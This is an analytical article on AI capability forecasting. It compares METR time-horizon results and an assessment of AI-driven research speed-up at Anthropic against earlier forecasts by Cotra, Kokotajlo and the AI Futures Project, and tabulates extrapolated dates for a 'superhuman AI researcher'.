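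By late 2026 METR's original exponential was far too low. Even if the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than reported, it would be almost 12 hours, well above the predicted seven hours. The reported horizon was also measured on harder tasks, so the change of task set probably doesn't explain the miss. The steady option in *AI 2027* did best because it gave extra weight to the faster progress of 2024, not because its curve had a better shape.

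The starting point can matter as much as the doubling time. A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours at the end of 2026. Cotra instead started from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, assumed roughly the same doubling time, and got somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra then raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up.

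That forecast looks very good so far, but METR has changed its tasks twice since Cotra made it, later the same month and again in November. The 27-hour result could be off by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, so it is compatible with anything from 12 to 62 hours, which includes all of Cotra's central range of 15 to 40 hours.

Other forecasts from around that time were similar. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Cotra also predicted a record score of 169 for the end of the year on the ECI, which doesn't depend on METR's tasks. Epoch AI later projected a similar score, about 170, from its trend.

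Kokotajlo's expectations for the growth rate did less well. In December 2025 he thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as reinforcement learning took up most of the available computing power. He also doubted that the faster trend in time horizons was the start of a singularity, because other benchmarks had sped up too and the argument for super-exponential growth applied only to horizons. The one to two years are not over, but METR's assessment of Anthropic soon led him and his colleagues to expect progress to speed up instead.

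### The revision of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts five days after METR published that assessment. They inferred from it that AI was providing a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had given a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up at least that large by November.

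The surprise concerned the part of the model that had pushed the forecast later by the most a year earlier, when the AI Futures Project concluded that AI would contribute much less to research before fully automating coding than it had originally forecast. The original forecast had overstated that contribution, partly because of a bug, but if METR is right, the correction went too far.

The 1.7-fold figure is uncertain. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, its contribution was between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. At 1.2-fold, the model's earlier forecasts would have been much more accurate.

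Lifland and colleagues now compare several simple extrapolations with their full model. They are forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher", their term for AI that could replace a company's whole research staff.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of AI's productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
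| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can sustain its own acceleration | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A straight line gives an earlier date here than an exponential because the two methods extend different quantities. Several of the simple methods give dates in 2027 or 2028 even without assuming that automation will speed up progress further. With a target this close, the forecast date depends more on the recent pace and the assumed distance to the target than on the shape of the curve.

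The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them use METR's assessment or data from Anthropic, often estimates by Anthropic's staff, so an error in those sources would shift several of the forecast dates. The methods also assume that the recent pace will continue, but it may not if larger models or a burst of reinforcement learning caused much of it.

The February 2027 date is the most fragile. Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times with different settings and kept only the runs that matched the speed-up. Few did, so the date depends on a small group of unusually fast runs. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

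The group's overall forecast is still 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo expected faster progress than the other members did, and gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.
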